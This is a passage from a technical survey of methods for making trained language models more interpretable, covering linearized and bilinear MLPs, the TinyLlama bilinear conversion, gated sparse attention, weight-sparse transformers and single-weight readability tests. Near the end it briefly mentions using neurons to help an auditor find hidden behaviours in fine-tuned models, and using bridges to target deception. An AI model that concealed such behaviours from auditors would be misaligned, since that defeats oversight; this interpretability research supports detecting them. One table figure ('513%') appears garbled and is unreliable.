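| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
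| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513% |

In the larger models, most middle layers can be replaced without raising perplexity much, but each figure was measured with every other MLP intact. When Balogh progressively replaced several middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, five of the 24 layers could be made linear without increasing perplexity after light fine-tuning.

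After longer fine-tuning, on 118 million tokens, a version with four linear layers had 10.2% lower perplexity than the original model. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear MLPs in those layers were "actively harmful", but the control doesn't support this. Ordinary fine-tuning with every MLP in place lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so perplexity was about 5% higher with the four linear layers than with the MLPs kept. A gated version lowered perplexity by 17.3%, more than the control, but its gated layers aren't linear because the gates send each position through either the linear map or the full MLP.

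Even just knowing when a layer needs its nonlinearity would help analysts. Balogh first suspected that function words (such as "the" and "of") needed it and content words didn't, but the evidence didn't support this. Tokens that needed the full MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles were no more likely than others to need it in another set (correlation 0.04).

### Straightening one neuron at a time

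A gentler option is to make ReLUs linear individually, by pushing the slope of each one's negative side towards 1. *Interpreting Neural Networks by Reducing Nonlinearities during Training* describes a simple method that moves each slope a little closer to 1 after every training step. It starts only once the training error is below 0.01 and pushes harder as the error falls, so the network learns the task before it loses its nonlinearities.

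The demonstration network had 20 such neurons in four hidden layers. It learned to compute in₁ XOR in₂, in₃ XOR in₄ and in₁ · in₂ from noisy zeros and ones. Only two neurons were still bent at the end, so 90% of the nonlinearities had gone and four cases described the whole network. For the first output, the extracted rule was roughly:

- If in₁ + in₂ is below 1, output 1.01(in₁ + in₂).
- If in₁ + in₂ is above 1, output 2.02 − 1.01(in₁ + in₂).

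At (1, 1) this gives 0, as XOR should. The other rules matched their tasks too. The procedure counts a neuron as linear once its slope passes 0.9995, so rounding the slope to 1 changes the function very slightly.

Researchers have also replaced activations with linear functions in image classifiers, mainly to make them faster. *Layer Folding* (2021) learns which activations can be removed from a pretrained network, then merges the linear layers on either side of them. *VanillaNet* (2023) gradually turns activations into the identity function on a schedule during training, then merges layers in the same way. Selective linearization removes ReLUs for private inference, where a server computes on encrypted data and each ReLU is slow to compute. Removing a ReLU can also make a network easier to analyse, because it halves the largest possible number of on/off patterns and leaves one fewer neuron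 that could be unstable for a verifier.

The demonstration network's task needed only two bends. A language model presumably needs a great many, and even a thousand would allow far too many cases to list. For such models, a more promising target is a layer that is nonlinear but can still be analysed with linear algebra.

### The bilinear layer

Many current language models use a *gated* MLP, SwiGLU, which computes

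P[(Wx) ⊙ SiLU(Vx)]

where W, V and P are weight matrices. Removing SiLU leaves the *bilinear layer*, P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]. It is still nonlinear, because it multiplies two functions of x together.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, show how to read such a layer from its weights. Let w_a and v_a be row a of W and V. Neuron a then computes

(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x

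This is a *quadratic form*, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. To find what drives the layer's output in some direction u, such as the direction that raises one token's logit, add up the neurons' matrices, weighting each by p_a, the amount that neuron a writes along u:

Q = ½ Σ_a p_a (w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ)

The output along u is xᵀQx. Averaging each matrix with its transpose changes nothing, since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, but it makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ, so

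xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)²

Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no cross-terms, and the sum equals the layer's output on every possible input.

Take a layer with two inputs and one neuron, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so that it outputs x₁x₂. Its matrix Q has 0 on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which gives

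x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The layer therefore detects when both features are present, and the eigenvectors show how it does so.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found almost the same structure in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature reverses the expected sentiment of the next word after a negation such as "not". Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, while sentiment and negation together strongly activate the positive one. When the output feature is active, predictions from the two eigenvectors have a correlation of 0.66 with its activity.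 Pearce, Dooms and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

The results are cleaner for handwritten digits. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained a classifier with one bilinear layer of width 300 on MNIST. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Many of the leading eigenvectors look like the digit or one of its strokes, and the top five or so were very similar in networks trained from different random starts. Adding noise during training made the eigenvectors easier to read. Without it, they also had large values at the edges of the image, where there is rarely any ink, probably because the network had overfitted to unusual images.

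The later paper also used the method on a public challenge to find the hidden rule a classifier had learned for labelling digits. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. The method couldn't analyse the challenge's original network, which had ordinary activations, so it was applied to a bilinear replacement trained on the same task. In that network, a single eigenvector contained the rule.

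### Where eigenvectors stop helping

Depth is the biggest problem. In a two-layer network, each eigenvector of the second layer becomes an output direction for the first layer, and each of these directions has its own full set of eigenvectors. A network with n layers of width d therefore has dⁿ eigenvectors in the first layer for each output. That is 90,000 per digit for two layers of width 300. For 22 layers of width 2,048, the size of TinyLlama, it is about 10⁷³, even before considering attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) points out that the combined tensor of a deep network splits into smaller tensors, one for each layer, that many branches share. This makes it possible to store the tensor and compute with it, but there are still too many paths for a person to read.

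Analysts can study each layer separately instead, but they then need to know which output directions matter. For layers in the middle of a language model, Pearce and colleagues take these directions from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis again depends on data, which reading the weights was meant to avoid. The results also depend on how well the autoencoder has been trained. In one test, the average correlation between features and their two-eigenvector approximations rose from 0.17 to 0.59 when the autoencoder received 16 times as much training, although its reconstruction error barely changed.

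A single eigenvector can also mix several meanings. Because each term is a square, inputs matching eᵢ and −eᵢ have the same effect. One eigenvector for the digit 1 has strokes slanting one way in its positive part and another way in its negative part, so it responds to either slant. In a small language model, the top eigenvector for the word "swim" responds to phrases like "love to" and to phrases about putting on clothes, presumably because the next word could be "swimsuit". The eigenvectors for one output must also be perpendicular, but there is no reason to expect the underlying features to be.

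### Fading out the gate

The *Swish* function connects SwiGLU to the bilinear layer through a single parameter:

Swish_β(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

The function x·sigmoid(βx) is SiLU at β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is ½ for every input, so the function is x/2, and replacing the next matrix P with P/2 absorbs the factor of ½ exactly. Lowering β from 1 to 0 is therefore a continuation with λ = 1 − β that starts at exactly SiLU and ends at an exactly linear function.

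| β | x = 2 | x = −2 | x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | −0.24 | 20.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | −0.54 | 20.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 10.00 |

SiLU nearly shuts off a neuron whose gate input is negative. The conversion removes this effect, as the middle column shows, because a bilinear layer lets the neuron through at full strength with the sign reversed.

The last column suggests that lowering β at a steady rate isn't ideal. With s = sigmoid(βx), the output changes with β at the rate x²s(1 − s), which is greatest at β = 0 for every nonzero x. During the ramp, this rate rises from 0.42 to 1 for x = 2, and from almost 0 to 100 for x = 20. A linear ramp therefore hardly changes the output for the largest gate inputs until near the end, when it changes it very fast. Slowing the ramp near β = 0 would probably be safer, but the published conversions used linear ramps.

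### The TinyLlama conversion

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried the conversion on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β linearly from 1 to 0 over about 105 million tokens of web text in one run and set it to 0 from the start in another. Both runs reached the same final loss. They also trained a bilinear version for longer, and fine-tuned the original model on the same kind of text as a control.

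| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| Original, fine-tuned | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The converted bilinear model beats the untouched original only because the original was pretrained on a different mix of text. Compared with the fine-tuned original, its loss is 0.156 nats higher after the same number of tokens, or about 17% higher perplexity. After the bilinear model is fine-tuned on 500 million tokens, the gap is 0.060 nats, or about 6%. That is almost five times as much fine-tuning as the original received, but the original had stopped improving by 105 million tokens, while the bilinear model was still improving at 500 million.

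The later paper used a better-matched control. It lowered β over 120 million tokens, held it at zero for another 280 million, and compared the result with a SwiGLU model fine-tuned on the same number of tokens. The gap was about 0.05 nats and still shrinking.

The bilinear architecture itself may cause part of the gap. When Pearce and colleagues trained 30-million-parameter models from scratch on children's stories, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. The difference almost vanished when the models were compared at equal training time instead of equal data. If the same holds for TinyLlama, most of its gap comes from incomplete retraining, though models this small are weak evidence for larger ones.

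The sudden switch worked as well as the ramp, which is surprising because GPT-2 broke when researchers froze all its LayerNorms at once. TinyLlama kept its normalization layers, which may have stopped errors from growing from layer to layer. The comparison may also understate the ramp's benefit, because the ramped model became fully bilinear only at the end of training, while the suddenly switched model had all 105 million tokens to adapt to its final form.

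Two runs with equal loss may also differ in how much of the original model's internal computation they kept. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn that the conversion "may alter knowledge and circuits in a way we cannot predict", and recommend deploying the bilinear version as well as studying it. Their published eigenvector analyses all use models that were bilinear from the start, so it is not yet known whether a converted model's eigenvectors are as readable.

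The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) states that a bilinear model requires training from scratch. This is too strong, since converting TinyLlama took 500 million tokens, less than 0.02% of its pretraining data. However, the survey's example is Llama 3 8B, and nobody seems to have published a full bilinear conversion of a model that large, or one that completely closes the gap with the original model.

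Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, try to avoid the loss of performance by using a different gate. In small models trained from scratch on children's stories, their gate had a final loss of 1.902, compared with 1.904 for SwiGLU and 1.907 for the bilinear layer. On images, its most important weight eigenvectors were nearly the same as a bilinear network's. But the gate is still a nonlinear function of each neuron's input, so it loses the main advantage of the bilinear form, which is that the eigenvectors add up exactly to the layer's output.

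### How weights adapt to their activation function

Networks can often learn equally well with very different activation functions, yet a trained network may depend heavily on the one it has. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) show both in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* SwiGLU's gate uses SiLU, which keeps growing as its input grows. They replaced SiLU with a function proportional to tanh(g)/cosh(g), which peaks at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. When trained from scratch with three random seeds, models with this closed tail had a loss 0.11% lower than SwiGLU models at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million.

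They then suppressed the upper tail in the trained SwiGLU models, without retraining. In the larger models, capping the gate raised the loss by 0.12 nats, smoothly weakening it raised the loss by 0.30 nats, and removing the tail raised the loss by 0.96 nats. The 0.96-nat increase is more than 200 times the difference in loss between the two kinds of model when each was trained with its own gate. All three interventions harmed the larger models more than the smaller ones.

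The SwiGLU and closed-tail models probably reach similar losses because their other weights adapt to whatever gate is present during training. In the larger SwiGLU models, inputs above 0.88 produced 51% of the gates' total output, measured by squared size. In the closed-tail models, such inputs were almost as common but produced only 8%.

The rise in loss after an abrupt swap of activation functions is a poor guide to whether the target architecture is good enough, because a large rise may show only that the old weights don't suit the new function. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could turn a trained SwiGLU model into a closed-tail one, and their models are tiny. The TinyLlama results suggest that weights can readapt to a new gate, but that full recovery takes more than a few hundred million tokens.

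Readaptation can also remove the behaviour that researchers wanted to study. Adjacent layers in language models partly cancel each other's contributions to the residual stream, and earlier researchers suggested that each layer filters out bad updates from the one before. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) traces most of the cancellation to the SiLU activation function. SiLU's output is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a neuron whose gate is closed still lets through a small, sign-reversed copy of what it reads. Together, many such neurons partly cancel what the previous layer wrote, whether or not it was useful.

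Dam and Gopalakrishnan gradually reduced this negative side to zero during continued pretraining, and most or all of the cancellation disappeared. The cancellation persisted in control models that kept the negative side but lost as much performance, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the change. Someone who converted the activation first and then looked for cancellation between layers would have found little or none, and might have wrongly concluded that the same was true of the original model.

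## Making weights and attention sparse

A network with simplified activation functions can still have dense connections. Researchers could cut two kinds of connection in a transformer, weights and attention edges. Weights are fixed once training ends. An attention edge links one position in the text to another within one head, and its strength differs for every text. Most work on sparse weights trains new models from scratch, but an already trained model can be converted to use sparse attention.

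### A gate on every attention edge

Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every position passes at least a little information to every later one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give each attention edge of a pretrained model a gate that is either open (1) or shut (0):

P(gateᵢⱼ = 1) = sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ gateᵢⱼ · softmaxᵢⱼ · vⱼ

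Here qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j, and softmaxᵢⱼ is the usual attention weight. The gate reuses the head's existing queries and keys, so the original weights load unchanged. Training samples every gate at random. A random binary choice has no useful gradient, so the method uses a standard smooth approximation to compute gradients.

Training aims to reduce the expected number of open edges, which is the sum of the gate probabilities. If a head has three edges with q · k equal to 4, 0 and −4, their gates open with probabilities 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02, so the expected number is 1.5. A simple penalty on the softmax weights would leave many of them small but nonzero, so information could still pass through those edges.

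The middle edge in the example is shut half the time from the first step, so this path does not start exactly at the original model. Adding a positive constant inside the sigmoid would open nearly all the gates at the start, but Draye and colleagues found this unnecessary because the models recovered within a few steps.

A shut gate also doesn't remove a position's influence completely. It blocks the value, but the key still adds to the sum that softmax divides by. GPT-2's heads divide q · k by 8 before softmax, so an edge with q · k = −8 has a softmax score of −1. Its gate opens only about once in 3,000 samples, but it adds 37% as much to that sum as an edge with a score of 0. Many shut positions together could noticeably weaken an open edge. A verifier would have to include this effect, though it may not matter much to someone drawing a circuit.

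### How the loss limit sets the pace

It is hard to know in advance how strongly to penalise open edges. Draye and colleagues avoid choosing by setting a limit τ on the loss and minimising the expected number of open edges subject to loss ≤ τ. They turn this into a single objective with a *Lagrange multiplier*, ν, which is the price of exceeding the limit:

(expected open edges) + ν · (loss − τ)

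Training alternates between two steps. The weights move to lower this objective, and then the multiplier moves to raise it:

ν ← ν + η · (loss − τ)

where η is a step size and ν stays positive. Shutting an edge lowers the first term by 1 and raises the second by ν times the increase in loss, so it is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 1/ν in loss.

Suppose τ = 3.50, ν = 10 and η = 50 (far larger than in practice, to make the changes visible). Shutting an edge is then worthwhile if it raises the loss by less than 0.1 nats.

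1. The loss is 3.46, which is 0.04 below the limit. The multiplier falls to 10 − 50 × 0.04 = 8, and the acceptable cost per edge rises to 0.125. More edges shut.
2. The loss rises to 3.53, which is 0.03 above the limit. The multiplier rises to 8 + 50 × 0.03 = 9.5, and the acceptable cost falls to 0.105. Some edges reopen, or the weights have time to adapt.

The actual step sizes were 0.1 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for OLMo-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. While OLMo trained, the pressure towards sparsity rose slowly and the loss stayed at the limit. When the loss spiked at around 100,000 steps, the pressure fell automatically and the model recovered.

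This works well when safe steps shrink along the path, because the model loses edges only as fast as it can do without them. But the multiplier depends only on the average loss, so it would not respond if the model jumped to an unrelated solution with the same loss. Draye and colleagues add a distillation term, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which gives some protection against such jumps and also made training more stable.

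A more obvious method is to keep only the k strongest edges for each query. Draye and colleagues report that imposing this limit on a trained model ruins its performance, and that k is hard to choose. The method also gives every query the same number of edges, whereas their GPT-2 averaged far fewer than one per query.

### Under half a percent of the edges

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
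|---|---|---|
| Original loss (nats) | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their limits, so their perplexity rose by roughly 2% and 4%. These increases may understate how much sparse attention hurt performance, because they are relative to the original models. A control given the same extra training with ordinary attention might have improved, as GPT-2 did in the LayerNorm experiments. A control for OLMo would probably have improved less, because OLMo's extra training used its original pretraining data.

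The sequences are also very short. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens and OLMo 2,048. In a 64-token text, each head has 2,080 possible edges, and 0.22% of those is about five. Longer texts contain more information that a head might need to retrieve. In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues fine-tuned dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B with 8,192-token sequences. The sparse version used about 0.4% of its edges and found a sentence hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the dense version. On retrieving a hidden passkey, the sparse version scored 92.2% and the dense version 92.5%.

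To measure how much simpler the circuits had become, they ranked heads and edges by the effect of disabling each one, then kept the highest-ranked until these explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a prompt that asks GPT-2 to repeat a string of letters, the sparse model needed 9 heads and the original 61. The other tasks were:

- for GPT-2, working out which of two people receives something, and completing a range of years with a later year
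- for OLMo, a longer version of the two-person task, and naming the right argument in a function's documentation

Across these tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The reduction in heads is fairly modest, but it is better evidence that the computation is simpler, because some of the reduction in edges follows automatically from the sparse models having so few edges left.

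For example, given the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Computing a graph of these influences took minutes for the sparse model instead of hours, because shut edges have exactly zero influence and the calculation can skip them.

Sparse attention also removed most of GPT-2's attention sinks, whereas removing LayerNorm had left most of them in place. Attention to the first token remained mostly in the first three layers and was close to zero in later ones.

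These circuits belong to the converted model and are not simplified versions of the original's. Draye and colleagues found that only 40–50% of the most important heads for each task were the same in the two GPT-2s. Individual edges overlapped by 5–10%, not far above the 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers say they never aimed to preserve the original circuit and want the model to reorganise its computation. That is reasonable if people deploy the sparse model, but the circuits are much less useful for explaining why the original did something.

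### Training with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights sparse instead. The OpenAI team trained its main models from scratch on Python code rather than converting trained ones, so the models had no earlier capability to preserve.

After each training step, the method keeps the largest entries in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, it keeps steadily fewer entries, going from all of them to a final target of about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It limits activations much less strictly, allowing about 1 in 4 to be nonzero.

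For example, if four weights are 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and the limit is two, they become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The zeroed weights still receive gradients and can become nonzero again. But each starts from zero at the next step, so a single update has to make it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight kept. This is probably one reason Gao and colleagues think their training doesn't search efficiently for the best pattern of connections. They also had to raise the learning rate as the weights became sparser, in proportion to one over the square root of the number remaining. Without this change, starting dense and gradually removing weights gave no benefit.

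They tested the models on 20 simple coding tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to decide whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable, depending on whether it is a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer about 86% probability, while every other component was fixed at its average value. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Disabling only the circuit's components severely damaged performance, so the full model was using them.

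### One circuit in full

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The final token's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the score of the matching closing mark.

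The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have only 41 connections in the whole model, including the 9 in this circuit, so someone could check all of them by hand.

The circuit for closing nested lists gives stronger evidence of understanding because it led to a correct prediction. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens, and another treats a high average as a sign that the list is nested. A very long nested list should therefore dilute the average and cause the model to close the list as if it were not nested. Gao and colleagues found that this happened, and that dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

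However, they chose these circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a researcher-day on each. The full list circuit is also more complicated than the simplified account. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of that account add another 1,217.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but found evidence that the extracted circuits don't reflect what the models compute. The search rewards any small subnetwork that does the task, even if the full model does it another way. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that fixing components outside the circuit at their average values is an imperfect test. The list-length prediction is better evidence of faithfulness than circuit size, because the predicted failure occurred in the full model.

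### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that networks with this kind of sparsity will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

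*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by one of the same researchers, explains why they accept such a large disadvantage. Zeroing weights guarantees few interactions and rules out *interference weights*, connections that serve no purpose and exist only because features share neurons. The post treats having to train a new model as a drawback of the method rather than its goal.

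### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried to make a sparse model explain a dense one that already existed. They trained the sparse model next to the dense one and connected the two with *bridges*, placed before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Besides the usual next-token loss, training uses three kinds of bridge loss:

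- *Translation*: the encoder's output should match the sparse model's activations, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's.
- *Dense to sparse*: if the dense model runs up to some point and the sparse model finishes from the translated activations, the predictions should match the dense model's own (measured by KL divergence).
- *Sparse to dense*: the same should hold when the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes.

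The last two push the models to agree at every stage of the computation as well as at the end, but they cover only hybrids that switch between the dense and sparse models once. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so choosing the dense or sparse version of each gives 256 combinations, most of which switch several times.

The results are preliminary. In a four-layer sparse model, Gao and colleagues found a channel that encodes the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from "double" to "single", translated the change through a bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they altered a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, which had a weaker effect on the dense model.

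This shows that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that influences the right behaviour. It is only weak evidence that the two models compute the behaviour in the same way, since different mechanisms could use the same direction. Bridges also still require training a second, sparse network, which is very expensive. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the cost by covering only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

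### Factoring a trained model into sparse matrices

More recent work makes a dense model's own weights sparse. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This adds a layer of units between A and B, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

Replacing a weight matrix with a product of sparse matrices can work where deleting weights would fail, because the product can still be dense. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix of ones has 16 nonzero entries and no obvious one to delete. But it equals a column of four ones multiplied by a row of four ones, which together have only eight nonzero entries. The row adds up the inputs into a single unit, and the column sends that total to every output.

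For most matrices the match is only approximate. Yan and colleagues fix the number of nonzero entries and minimise the error in the matrix's outputs on a sample of real activations. They also tried matching the weights directly, without using activations. With 75% sparsity in one GPT-2 matrix, this brought the product closer to the original weights (a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415) but made the model's predictions worse.

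Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning only the remaining nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch using the method of Gao and colleagues, with the same 26.8 million nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. The conversion used about 21 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

That is a large reduction in training data, but the two models were compared at 68% sparsity, far below the 99.9% of the sparsest models trained from scratch. The converted model also keeps everything GPT-2 learned in its original training, so we would expect it to need much less data. The two sparse models perform similarly, but the comparison doesn't measure how much performance GPT-2 lost in the conversion.

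On two of four tasks, circuits in the converted model were about as small as in the model trained from scratch. On the other two, disabling the supposed circuit harmed the converted model's answers but barely harmed those of the model trained from scratch. The new units often seem meaningful. Of six important units in a circuit for comparing years, four responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning, particularly where an activation function mixes their effects.

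The method has been applied to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but only to one matrix at a time. The full conversion of GPT-2 replaced everything at once and then repaired the damage. Since errors built up across the layers, converting one layer at a time might work better at higher sparsity.

### Reading single weights

Small circuits suggest that sparse weights are easier to understand, but these circuits cover only chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether single weights have a recognisable role across all the text a model was trained on.

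They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those tokens. To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied and measured how much of the lost performance returned. They then repeated the test, restoring the weight only where the description didn't apply.

Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only on tokens where the description applies brings the loss to 2.001, those tokens account for 90% of the effect. If restoring it only on the other tokens brings the loss to 2.009, they account for 10%. The test requires at least 75% from the tokens where the description applies and at most 25% from the rest, so this description meets both thresholds. It must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, which excludes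 descriptions that are true almost everywhere.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed on the text used to write the description, on one new text, and reliably across ten new texts.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
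| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The best comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text (simple stories). One weight in the sparse coding model matters almost only on the words `import` and `from`. In the same model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, several of which have their own roles, such as handling one-digit or three-digit numbers.

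Even in the best model, most nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some may have failed only because the descriptions were too simple, since nearly all of them refer only to one token or its immediate neighbours. A description that passes shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Changing the language model shifted the percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

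The test's design may also make it harder for dense models. They spread their computation over many more weights, so removing one weight has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from noise. This is still a disadvantage for anyone trying to read the weights, but it doesn't show that the network's larger parts are unreadable.

### Sparse activations

A network can have sparse activations even if its weights are dense. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model from scratch on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can produce an output at each position.

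A language model scored each neuron by describing what activated it, then using the description to predict whether new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5% for those of a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50%. A dense model with equally wide layers scored 66.7%, so width alone explains little of the gain. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave its answer, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

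Korznikov and colleagues then reversed the usual conversion by training a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 of the sparse neurons. Compression can therefore produce heavy superposition, at least in a small model built for the purpose. The latest evidence suggests that ordinary training might not do this to large language models.

### Are dense networks already readable?

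If dense models are already readable, there is less reason to convert them. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored, and Cammarata treats them as a rough guide. In an older image classifier, almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable. Ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, raised the interpretable share to 99–100%. A better architecture can evidently make a network more readable without forcing it to be sparse, though Cammarata trained these networks from scratch rather than converting them.

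Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in text about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, which explains why it responds to two seemingly unrelated topics. They also found that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts.

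These results are compatible with the tests of single weights, because a neuron can have a clear function even if none of its weights does. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. Knowing that a neuron represents "John" helps to explain a prediction, but not what made the neuron activate. Explaining that requires tracing its inputs, which is much easier with nine connections than with 768. The language models studied also differ greatly in size. The dense models in the single-weight tests were tiny, while Cammarata's 90% estimate comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "John" neuron from one with 8 billion.

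Readable neurons may also help less with rare or unforeseen behaviour. Responding to the claims about clean neurons, testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems nobody had yet observed, including outside the training data. A description based on a neuron's usual activations could miss such problems.

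But neurons in unconverted models are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models without training anything new. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering behaviour with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

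Conversion could therefore add most by reducing the number of connections and neurons behind each prediction. Attention may be the most promising target, since the findings about neurons cover only MLPs and don't explain why a head moves information from one position to another. Sparse attention is also the only conversion here that researchers have applied throughout a model with billions of parameters. Draye and colleagues suggest combining it with sparse weights, which would simplify both kinds of connection.

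## Replacing attention with recurrent or linear modules

Attention conversion replaces softmax attention in some or all layers with a module that processes the text in order and keeps a fixed-size memory, whereas sparse attention keeps softmax but removes most of the connections between tokens. Researchers have converted attention mainly for speed, which does not necessarily make the network easier to analyse. A softmax layer is slower on long texts because it stores the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory and the work for each new token grow with the length of the text.

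### From softmax to a running state

At position t, softmax attention computes (leaving out the usual scaling)

o_t = Σᵢ exp(q_t · kᵢ) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(q_t · kᵢ)

where i runs over all positions up to t. The exponential mixes the query with each key, so the layer can't add anything up until it knows the query. *Linear attention* replaces exp(q · k) with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ turns a vector into a list of features. Now φ(q_t) is a common factor and comes out of both sums:

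o_t = φ(q_t)ᵀS_t / (φ(q_t) · z_t)

S_t = S_{t−1} + φ(k_t)v_tᵀ

z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t)

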